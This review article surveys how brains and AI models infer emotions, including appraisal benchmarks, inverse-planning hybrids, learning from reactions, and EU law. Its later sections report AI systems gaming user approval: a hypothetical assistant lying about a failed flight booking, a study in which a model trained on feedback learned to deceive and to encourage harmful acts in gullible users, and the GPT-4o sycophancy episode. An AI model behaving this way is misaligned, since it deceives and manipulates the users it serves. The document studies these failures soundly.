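Researchers disagree about whether the brain represents emotions independently of the evidence for them, and if so where. Peelen, Atkinson and Vuilleumier (2010), in *Supramodal Representations of Perceived Emotions in the Human Brain*, had people rate the intensity of emotions in faces, bodies and voices. They found activity patterns common to all three in the medial prefrontal cortex and the left superior temporal sulcus. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract Representations of Emotions Perceived From the Face, Body, and Whole-Person Expressions*, instead found a common code in the left postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes touch.

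*Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* comes closest to a failure to replicate. Its participants did a task unrelated to emotion, and the brain patterns were specific to face, voice or body expressions. The paper attributes the difference from earlier studies to the task, since those studies had asked people to recognise the emotions. Kliemann, Richardson and colleagues (2018) also note that responses in the medial prefrontal cortex and in areas that process faces depend on whether emotion matters to the task.

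The 2015 study could have the same limitation, because rating how intense a character's experience is requires thinking about her feelings. The event features may therefore describe what happens when people deliberately work out how someone feels. The result is still relevant to the behavioural experiments, in which people do this, but it may not apply to someone who notices a colleague's mood in passing.

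*Neural Representations of Emotions in Visual, Auditory, and Modality‐Independent Regions* reports that the neural patterns reflect each person's own concepts of emotion. If so, ratings from strangers will describe a participant's brain activity imperfectly, which could be another reason for the low correlations in the 2015 study.

### What the scans add to the ratings

Brain scans avoid one weakness of the behavioural experiments, in which researchers supply the emotion words. People in the scanner chose no emotion words, yet their brain activity differed with the kind of event. The location of these activity patterns also supports treating emotion attribution as part of reasoning about minds. Inferring a feeling from a face, rather than from an event, seems to rely more on the superior temporal sulcus, and Saxe and Houlihan cite evidence that either ability can be impaired without the other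 in some neurodegenerative diseases.

Several other explanations remain possible. Skerry and Saxe accept that the patterns may represent general knowledge about events, which people also use for other purposes. Thornton and Tamir (2024) propose that the brain's representations of situations and mental states are sums of its representations of the actions they make possible. The pattern for anger, for example, might combine those for shouting, complaining and walking out. Two emotions with similar causes could then have similar patterns because they lead to similar behaviour.

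The study also can't separate an intuitive theory from learned links between features and emotions, because people supplied the feature ratings. Skerry and Saxe point out that a list of features leaves out the order of events. A woman who vows to keep to her diet and then eats a whole cake feels different from one who eats the cake and then makes the vow. Raters could tell that only the first woman has broken a promise to herself, but the list would then contain their conclusion without showing how they reached it.

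Few of these experiments test the comparisons that models with computed appraisals make. One exception is a 2009 study by Canessa and colleagues, who scanned people watching someone else's gamble turn out worse than the option that person had rejected. Some of the regions that responded also respond to one's own regret. This suggests that observers' brains are sensitive to counterfactuals about other people, but not that they calculate them as the models do.

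The Split or Steal model could provide a stricter test because it computes its appraisals. Researchers could scan people as they read about two players, only one of whom was warned that her opponent would steal. If patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex differed between the players by about as much as the model's appraisals do, that would be evidence that the brain performs the model's computation, which human ratings of finished stories can't provide.

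## How well language and multimodal models make these inferences

The models in the earlier sections apply a theory of emotion that researchers wrote as equations. A large language model instead learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, including countless descriptions of people getting or not getting what they wanted. Multimodal models also take in images, and some take in sound. Houlihan and colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models lacked causal reasoning. If so, these models should do badly on questions about feelings that require more than familiar associations.

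### Filling in the missing variable

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now several generations old, but the study's design is still useful. It starts from a causal graph in which an outcome and two appraisals lead to an emotion.

In one story, Amy has applied to two colleges. A language model wrote two versions of each of three facts: which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. These combine into eight scenarios, and appraisal theory assigns an emotion to each. If Amy misses out on the college she wanted and thinks she had no influence, for example, she should be disappointed. Each question hides the outcome, the emotion or one of the two appraisals and asks for it, so the eight scenarios produce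 32 questions per story. Ten stories varied goal congruence and control, and another ten varied safety and expectedness. Asking every question with and without a picture of the character's face brings the total to 1,280.

They also asked 567 people the questions, with about 20 answering each one, and treated the most common answer as correct. They measured agreement between people by how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others. Each row of the table compares this rate with how often one model matched the majority.

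| Hidden variable | Other appraisal or appraisals in the story | Agreement between people | Model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Goal congruence, control | 64.0% | 62.3% (Claude) |
| Outcome | Goal congruence, control | 91.7% | 80.9% (GPT-4) |
| Outcome | Safety, expectedness | 76.1% | 90.4% (GPT-4) |
| Goal congruence | Control | 86.1% | 88.6% (GPT-4) |
| Control | Goal congruence | 72.8% | 86.8% (Claude) |
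| Safety | Expectedness | 70.3% | 60.9% (Claude) |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time for emotions, which had four options, and 50% of the time for the rest. GPT-4's advantage on goal congruence could be due to chance, but several of the other differences are too large for that.

A model that scores higher than people on this measure is not necessarily better at judging feelings. Suppose that on every question, 70% of people choose the most popular answer. People then score 70% on average, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%. A model of observers should behave this way, but its answer could still be wrong about what Amy feels.

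The stories also state the appraisals outright, for instance that Amy thinks the decision is mostly random. The models had to combine appraisals or work out a missing one, but they never had to infer all of them from a description of events, which is often the hardest part for the modeller.

Adding faces raised agreement on emotions by 8.9 percentage points, but Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the stories about goals and control fell from 87.0% to 73.1%. Every face matched the emotion in its story, so the test doesn't show whether models weigh conflicting cues by their reliability, as the formula for combining cues predicts.

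### Newer tests of appraisal reasoning

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) present emotion reasoning as a test of theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's mental states. They adapted Split or Steal into written stories and added versions about a business deal and a romantic commitment. In 432 stories, a model read what both characters did and how one of them appraised the result, then picked that character's main emotion from six options. In another 150 questions, the model was given the emotion and had to infer the outcome and the appraisals.

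On the forward task, Gemma 7B was right 57.9% of the time, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%, while guessing would be right 17% of the time. Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models relied mostly on quick associations. Some, such as Gemma, predicted strong anger whenever a story mentioned unfairness, whatever the outcome.

These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answers came from appraisal theory instead of from people. Gandhi and colleagues found that labels derived from theory can be a poor guide to what people think. In their stories about safety and expectedness, the theory's emotion matched the majority's choice only 41.5% of the time, while individual people matched the majority 69.4% of the time. Yeo and Jaidka also count it as a confusion that models linked both anger and disappointment to a player who cooperates and is betrayed, but human observers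 of Split or Steal attributed disappointment to that player too.

#### Comparing models with the person's own account

In *CAREBench* (May 2026), Sun, Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people about their own emotions. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and Britain. Each narrator explained how they saw the event, rated it on 22 appraisal items, and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read only the story and answered the same questions from the narrator's point of view.

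Six models did the same. The strongest were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The others were smaller open models, two of them trained on emotional or counselling text. The table shows how closely the two strongest matched the narrator's answers. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses emotions the narrator reported or adds ones the narrator didn't.

| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
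|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in intensity of negative emotions | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| F1 for negative emotions | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| F1 for positive emotions | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

Both models did better than the human observers on every measure in the table except F1 for positive emotions. Even there, Claude scored slightly higher than people (0.535 against 0.525) when the researchers pooled all the labels instead of averaging F1 over the stories. The models also explained how the narrator had seen the event. On most automatic measures, their explanations were slightly less like the narrator's own than the observers' were, but human judges more often rated the models' explanations as consistent with the narrator's.

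This is stronger evidence than a match with other observers, because the narrators knew how they had felt. But the human figures are averages of how well each observer did alone, and combining the judgements of all five might well have reduced their errors. The models may have had this advantage if their answers resemble an average of many people's.

The models were worst at judging who was responsible, how much control the narrator had, and how certain the situation was. They were better at judging whether the event mattered to the narrator. Sun and colleagues point out that children also learn to judge control and responsibility relatively late. That could mean models and children lack the same abilities, or that these appraisals are harder for anyone to infer from a story.

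The models were also poor at predicting which appraisals human observers would disagree about. When the researchers asked four of the open models to rate the same story repeatedly, the correlations between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among observers ranged from −0.06 to 0.20. Giving a model a description of each observer's background and personality did not reliably help. Gandhi and colleagues reported more encouraging results for their 2024 models, but compared them only with random guessing.

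#### Appraisals from video

The newest test, which Li, He and colleagues introduced in *From Surface to Depth* (October 2026), uses video. It gives models short clips and has them explain the person's feelings and choose one of eight labels. A program then scores how similar each explanation is in meaning to a reference text on six dimensions, including goal congruence, coping potential and accountability. Two of the six, arousal and action tendency, describe the emotional response more than the person's evaluation of the event.

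| Model | Received sound | Similarity of explanations (0–100) | Correct emotion label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 56.3 | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 49.5 | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 48.7 | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 48.3 | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | No | 45.6 | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Yes | 46.1 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 36.3 | 59.1% |
| CogEmo-MoE (the researchers' own model) | Yes | 70.6 | 71.4% |

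Models whose explanations of emotions were closer to the reference explanations were not better at naming the emotions. GPT-5.2 had the best explanations of any general-purpose model and nearly the worst accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that recognising an emotion doesn't imply understanding it. Sound may explain part of the pattern, since the two general-purpose models in the comparison that received it were also the most accurate. The researchers' own model was right 62.7% of the time without sound and 71.4% with it.

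The similarity scores penalise short answers as well as bad ones, because a model gets zero on any dimension that the reference covers and its answer omits. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference texts, which people then checked and corrected. The winning model was trained on text from the same process, so it had learned to write like the references. The comparison does not include human observers, so it is also unclear what a good score would be.

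These three tests cover models released between 2023 and August 2026, when Qwen3.8-Max came out. Scores for later flagship models don't seem to be available yet.

### Whether stating appraisals first helps

If appraisals link events to emotions, a model might judge emotions better after working out the appraisals. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, is a crude version of this. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, it raised models' agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average, and raised GPT-4's agreement on goal congruence from 71.1% to 88.6%.

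Prompts that mention appraisals have helped less. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three prompts for GPT-5-mini on emotional texts in 11 languages. The average scores were 38.0 for plain step-by-step reasoning, 39.0 for reasoning through appraisals, and 41.3 for a prompt based on the two-factor theory, which holds that an emotion combines bodily arousal with an interpretation of its cause.

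Sun and colleagues tested separately whether correct appraisals help and whether a model can produce them, two questions that such prompts combine. When they gave the models the narrator's own explanation of how they saw the event, the models rated the appraisals more accurately but hardly improved at choosing emotion labels for individual stories. When each model had to write the explanation itself, most got worse. GPT-5.2's F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.103 to about 0.53, below the human observers' score. The researchers noticed that the models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their explanations, which may have misled them when they named the emotions.

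These results probably differ from those of Gandhi and colleagues because the stories differ. Amy's story states most of her appraisals, so a model reasoning step by step only has to combine them. The narrators' stories leave more unsaid, so a model reasoning about them has to guess, and a wrong guess affects everything that follows, as it does in models with computed appraisals.

### Combining a language model with inverse planning

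A hybrid system divides the work. The language model suggests what someone might want and how a person with that want would act, and Bayes' rule does the rest. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built one called LAIP, which works as follows:

1. The language model lists possible preferences, such as "prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican", and a prior probability for each.
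2. It considers what the agent can see and do at this point.
3. For each preference in turn, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action.
4. After the agent acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference.
5. These results become the priors for the next action.

The researchers tested LAIP on a scenario in which someone chooses between three restaurants. She starts where she can see only the Chinese restaurant, which is open. She walks to a room where she can see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, she probably wanted Japanese food, but if it was open, her behaviour is hard to explain by any strong preference.

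The next table shows the calculation with only two possible preferences and invented probabilities.

| | Prefers Japanese | Prefers Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of walking past the Chinese restaurant | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Posterior after she walks past | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of turning back if the Japanese restaurant is closed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Final posterior if it is closed | 0.90 | 0.10 |
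| Probability of turning back if it is open | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Final posterior if it is open | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With 20 possible preferences and the Japanese restaurant closed, LAIP, which uses GPT-4o, gave a probability of 48.4% to the diner's true preference order (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly for the probabilities. Two other prompting methods gave increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, apparently because she ended up eating it.

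LAIP also did better than GPT-4o alone when choices revealed little. In another scenario, Alice chose a meal four times, but illness or a lack of options explained three of the choices. LAIP gave 37.1% to two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, while GPT-4o alone gave them 4.7% and mostly inferred that she liked plain food.

On a public benchmark about people searching for objects in a flat, LAIP running on GPT-4 inferred the person's goal correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. When the person had a false belief, LAIP was correct only 46.6% of the time, compared with 76.7% for humans.

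Other hybrids differ in how much they use the language model. In *AutoToM* (2025), the language model carries out every step of the inference and can work with any set of mental variables. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), it writes a small probabilistic program for the situation, and standard software then runs the inference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that predicts what its human partner would do under each possible goal and compares those predictions with what the partner does.

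All of these systems infer goals, beliefs or preferences. No hybrid that also handles emotions is known so far, though building one would require little that is new. Wu and colleagues took the probabilities of Grace's facial expressions from human ratings, but a language model could estimate them instead. The benchmarks suggest that its estimates would be least reliable for emotions that depend on who was responsible, such as anger and guilt.

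### Whether a model needs explicit structure

Some researchers think a system needs an explicit causal model, with separate variables for wants and beliefs, to handle situations unlike those it has learned from. Others think large language models have already learned much of this structure from text. Gandhi and colleagues lean towards the second view and take their results as a sign that the models have a conceptual understanding of emotions.

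The restaurant results support the first view, but only for the seven language models that Gelpí and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier. Having ordinary code apply Bayes' rule helped the smaller models most. GPT-4o did equally well when it applied the rule itself, as long as it had first estimated the probabilities one preference at a time. The benefit of separate code could therefore disappear in stronger models, while breaking the problem into steps might help for longer.

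Using a larger language model doesn't seem to be enough to match people at these inferences. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used versions of Llama 3.1 to estimate probabilities inside a Bayesian planner. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%. Their system reached 81.3% when they used small, specially trained models to steer a large one, compared with 93.0% for people.

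Explicit structure also lets researchers change one part of a model and see what follows. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that prompting a language model exposes no belief or desire that a researcher could edit. Their system uses simulated pedestrians' routes to infer what they want and believe. When the researchers edited an inferred belief so that the pedestrian thought a place was closed, the system generally predicted fewer visits there. However, it predicted destinations only about as well as a similar system that didn't have to base its predictions on explicit beliefs and desires.

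To test language models, Sun and colleagues took stories where the narrator and an observer disagreed, for instance about whether the narrator had any control, and replaced the narrator's explanation with the observer's. For Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model, the predicted appraisals mostly moved toward the observer's ratings, and so did the predicted intensity of the emotions. One of the models trained on emotional text hardly responded. The shifts don't prove causal reasoning, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but they are what we would expect from a model that uses appraisals to predict emotions.

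The 2023 claim is therefore too strong for current models. They can reason from appraisals to emotions and back, and the better ones respond sensibly when an appraisal changes. It is still unclear whether they can do this for unusual people and unfamiliar situations. Gelpí and colleagues cite work in which small changes to familiar puzzles about beliefs made language models fail, but that work dates from 2023, and the emotion benchmarks include no comparable test.

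The data for a good test already exist, because Houlihan and colleagues collected observers' predictions for 20 individual Split or Steal players. Yeo and Jaidka used the same game but graded their models against theory instead of those predictions. Researchers could give a current language model the same descriptions and check whether it adjusts its predictions for each player as well as the Split or Steal model does. They could then change the rules of the game so that remembering how contestants on the television show usually felt would no longer help.

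## What reactions add for systems that learn what people want

AI developers mostly use people's choices to teach their systems what people want. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Inverse planning also starts from choices. For beliefs b, desires d and a choice a:

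P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

A system that also sees the outcome o and the person's reaction x can add one more term:

P(b, d | a, o, x) ∝ P(x | b, d, a, o) × P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

Wu and colleagues used this formula for Grace, adding a term for her expression before she knew the outcome. The formula assumes that her wants and beliefs affect the outcome only through her choice. This is true if a train breakdown caused the outcome, but not if a friend who knows her wishes arranged it.

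A system would also have to calculate the reaction term instead of taking it from human ratings. The model by Houlihan and colleagues could do much of this, but it would still need an account of how each emotion shows in the face.

### Mistaken beliefs, unchosen events and strength of feeling

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book the slower and more expensive of two trains. She may like the scenery, or she may think the faster train is full. Both explain the request equally well. Then the railway cancels the slow train and moves her to the fast one, and she looks pleased. The figures in the table are invented.

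| | Prior | Chance of asking for the slow train | Posterior after the request | Chance of looking pleased | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the slow train | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| She prefers the fast train but thinks it is full | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| She prefers the fast train and knows it has seats | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

After the request, the assistant should think there is a 30% chance that she has an unusual preference. Her pleased look lowers that to 3% and makes a mistaken belief the most likely explanation, as dismay did for the guest who asked for tea. If 80% of people who like the slow train would look upset, but only 10% of others would, an upset look would have raised the chance to 77%.

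Reactions can also show what people think of events they didn't choose. If a developer changes an assistant's voice overnight, users haven't made a choice that could reveal their opinion, and those who keep using it may have no good alternative. The choice term is then the same for every explanation, so the system can infer their opinion only from its prior and their reactions.

Strength of feeling is harder to infer. In the softmax rule, choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. So if one person cares twice as much about the fast train as another but chooses half as consistently (half the β), they will pick it equally often. The first person should be more upset when she misses it, but people also differ in how much emotion they show. A system could probably learn that a user minds a missed train more than a cold meal, but it would struggle to learn that she minds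 it more than another user does.

### Why a smile is not a measure of value

A reaction depends on what a person expected as well as what she wanted. In the wheel game, the happiness observers attributed to players rose almost as much with each dollar of prediction error as with each dollar won. The equation from the first experiment by Ong and colleagues predicts that observers would rate someone who wins $60 after expecting $30 as happier than someone who wins $80 after expecting $90 (7.4 against 7.1 on the 9-point scale). A system that treated smiles as reward would therefore rank $60 above $80.

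Such a system would also undervalue anything it does reliably. An assistant that always finds the user a seat on the train would soon get no smiles for it, while one that failed half the time might get a smile whenever it succeeded. To correct for this, the system needs an estimate of what the user expected, which a model of her beliefs can provide but smile detection alone can't.

### Systems trained on people's reactions

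Engineers have trained machines on people's reactions for years without a model of appraisal and planning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a 2020 survey, lists robots whose reward was based on a teacher's smile or frown, or on a user's laughter.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a program that draws simple sketches. In a pilot with seven people, those who looked content or amused tended to rate a sketch highly, and those who looked sad or frowned in concentration tended to rate it poorly. The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches, and trained the program to make drawings that would produce more of the pleasant expressions. When 79 other people chose between sketches from the two versions, they preferred the retrained program 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times.

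This is a good result for so little data, and the raters' stated preferences confirm that the sketches had improved. But facial expressions were a noisy measure of what people thought of the sketches. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. They also looked sadder as the session went on, whatever the program drew. The retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces, which may be better drawings or may only be more likely to make people smile.

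In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied what a face can reveal about a task. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. They were not asked to teach the taxi anything, but their pay depended on its score, so the researchers knew what the participants wanted.

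A neural network learned to estimate from viewers' facial and head movements which of the three events had just happened. With these estimates, the taxi could use Bayes' rule to work out which ranking of the events best explained a viewer's reactions. In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi did better than random driving nine times, and in seven sessions it ended up favouring rewards that lead to the best driving. After some adjustment, the same network ranked eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish fairly well. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1.

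The signal was weak, though. When the six researchers tried to rank the events from the recorded faces, only one did significantly better than chance. The viewers also had money at stake and were watching closely, whereas most people near a robot are busy with something else.

#### Signals from brains, mice and messages

Some later work with robots uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, published in 2025, used the signals that occur when someone notices a robot making a mistake. A simulated arm trained on these signals to move objects around obstacles did much better than one rewarded only rarely, and about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-written reward.

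Reactions are an attractive signal for chatbots because only 1% to 3% of users give ratings, according to Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers. A model that used these signals predicted which of two answers a reader preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text and 50% for guessing. The mouse helped more than the eyes, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. These signals are useful evidence of attention but provide little evidence of feelings.

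Users also react in words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was less trustworthy because, on a site where people test chatbots, users often praised the model for complying with attempts to get around its safety rules. Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

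A system also has to tell whether a message is a reaction. A user who asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4 has said nothing about the email. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) rightly learns almost nothing from such a follow-up.

None of these systems seems to model appraisal. They infer a reward or preference directly from a signal, without estimating what the person expected or who she thought was responsible. Cui and colleagues come closest, because they infer which rewards would explain viewers' facial reactions. But they assume that changing expectations don't affect those reactions, and suggest modelling such expectations as an improvement. Their network also receives no information about what is happening in the task, which lets them reuse it with another robot but prevents it from comparing an event with what the viewer expected.

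### When the reaction becomes the goal

A system can use a reaction as evidence of what someone wants, or it can make the reaction its objective. Cui and colleagues' taxi used reactions as evidence, so a smile changed only the taxi's estimate of which events were valuable. Jaques and colleagues made reactions the objective of their sketching program, hoping this would make AI safer. They argued that a system motivated by people's satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests.

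People react to what they think has happened, so an assistant that aims to please them can do better by lying. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight, the booking system returns an error, and a second attempt has a 50% chance of working. The traveller will be pleased 90% of the time if the assistant says it has booked the flight, and 10% of the time if it says it hasn't. An honest assistant that tries again will please her 50% of the time, while one that claims success regardless will please her 90% of the time.

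An assistant that used her reaction as evidence would instead learn that she probably wants a seat, which is a reason to keep trying to book one. It could not tell from her smile whether she has a seat, because she would look equally pleased with a real booking and an invented one. For this to work, the o in the equation has to be the outcome as she understands it, and the assistant has to remember that her understanding came from what it told her.

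Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran almost this experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from simulated users. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement.

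The model learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for doing so. It used their descriptions to identify who was easily led and gave everyone else sensible advice, so the average conversation looked fine. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests without changing its behaviour much. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation.

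The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond and made some of them gullible, so the study shows what a model will learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. The evidence from real users concerns a milder fault, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

#### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

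OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. Its tests included the same kind of rating that it had added to the training, so they were unlikely to show that the ratings were misleading. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

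The account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and several changes happened at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. But experiments do confirm that people reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again.

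*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, from 2026, explains how training can magnify such a preference, even if it biases the ratings only slightly. Sycophancy increases if agreeable answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among all its answers. If, say, 20% of all answers endorse a user's mistake but 35% of the highest-scoring ones do, training the model to write more answers like the highest-scoring ones will make it endorse more mistakes.

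#### What has changed since

Researchers have since begun to measure users' approval of an assistant separately from its effects on them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, from 2026, compares users' opinions of four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic, with how much users change their minds and how good their finished writing is. It also cites an experiment in which sycophantic help, which people could have been happy with, hindered them from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

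Measuring sycophancy requires knowing when agreement is justified, since agreeing with a correct user is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also from 2026, describes a test that labels each of a user's claims for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can tell justified agreement from sycophancy.

Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with lies that users discover, such as the one about the missing flight. It helps less if users never find out or come to depend on the flattery. *Position*, a paper from August 2026 that argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, cites reports of people whose delusions deepened as a chatbot kept affirming them. Some of these people might have kept rating it highly for months.

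Adding an appraisal model would leave the hazard in place and could make it worse. People can pick events that make a Split or Steal player feel guilty. Similarly, a system that has an appraisal model and is told to maximise gratitude could lower a user's expectations and then exceed them. Whether the model makes the system more helpful or more manipulative depends on what the system uses it for.

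### Legal limits on reading emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved non-binding draft guidelines two days later.

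The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice and the way someone types. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, it also covers recruitment and probation. A manager who used a camera to find out whether an employee hates the late shift would be breaking it. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists examples that fall outside:

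- inferring emotions from written text
- detecting pain or fatigue, for instance in pilots
- tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers from their voices.

Most chatbots that learn from typed messages are therefore outside the ban, even at work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act permits may still be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

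The guidelines also distinguish detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, noting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that she is happy is. It isn't obvious how this applies to a system that infers what a person wants directly from her face, as Wu and colleagues' model does. Such a system might never label anyone happy or sad, yet an employer could learn far more from it than a worker's mood. A regulator could reasonably treat the emotion as implied, but a ban that explicitly covered inferences about wants and beliefs would leave less room for argument.

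### Privacy and consent

Cui and colleagues raise the main privacy objection to their own method. A company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their views on sensitive subjects, and use the results to make its messages more persuasive. Faces are a particular problem because people can't suppress a wince as easily as they can decline to click a rating button.

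Systems already respond to people's reactions. Search engines have long learned from clicks, and chatbot developers use ratings and follow-up messages. If reactions are going to shape these systems, a model that separates what someone wants from what she expected should make fewer mistakes about her than one that counts every smile as a success.

This is a fair argument for interpreting existing data more carefully but a poor one for collecting more, since a webcam captures things that clicks don't reveal. Errors in the inferences can also affect some people more than others. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may work worse for groups under-represented in the training data.

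Asking for consent also creates a practical difficulty, because people who know that a system is learning from their faces may fake or hide their reactions. Participants in the taxi experiment agreed to be recorded, but the researchers told them only that the recordings were for research, so that they would react naturally. A company that explains more openly what it is doing may learn less from people's reactions.
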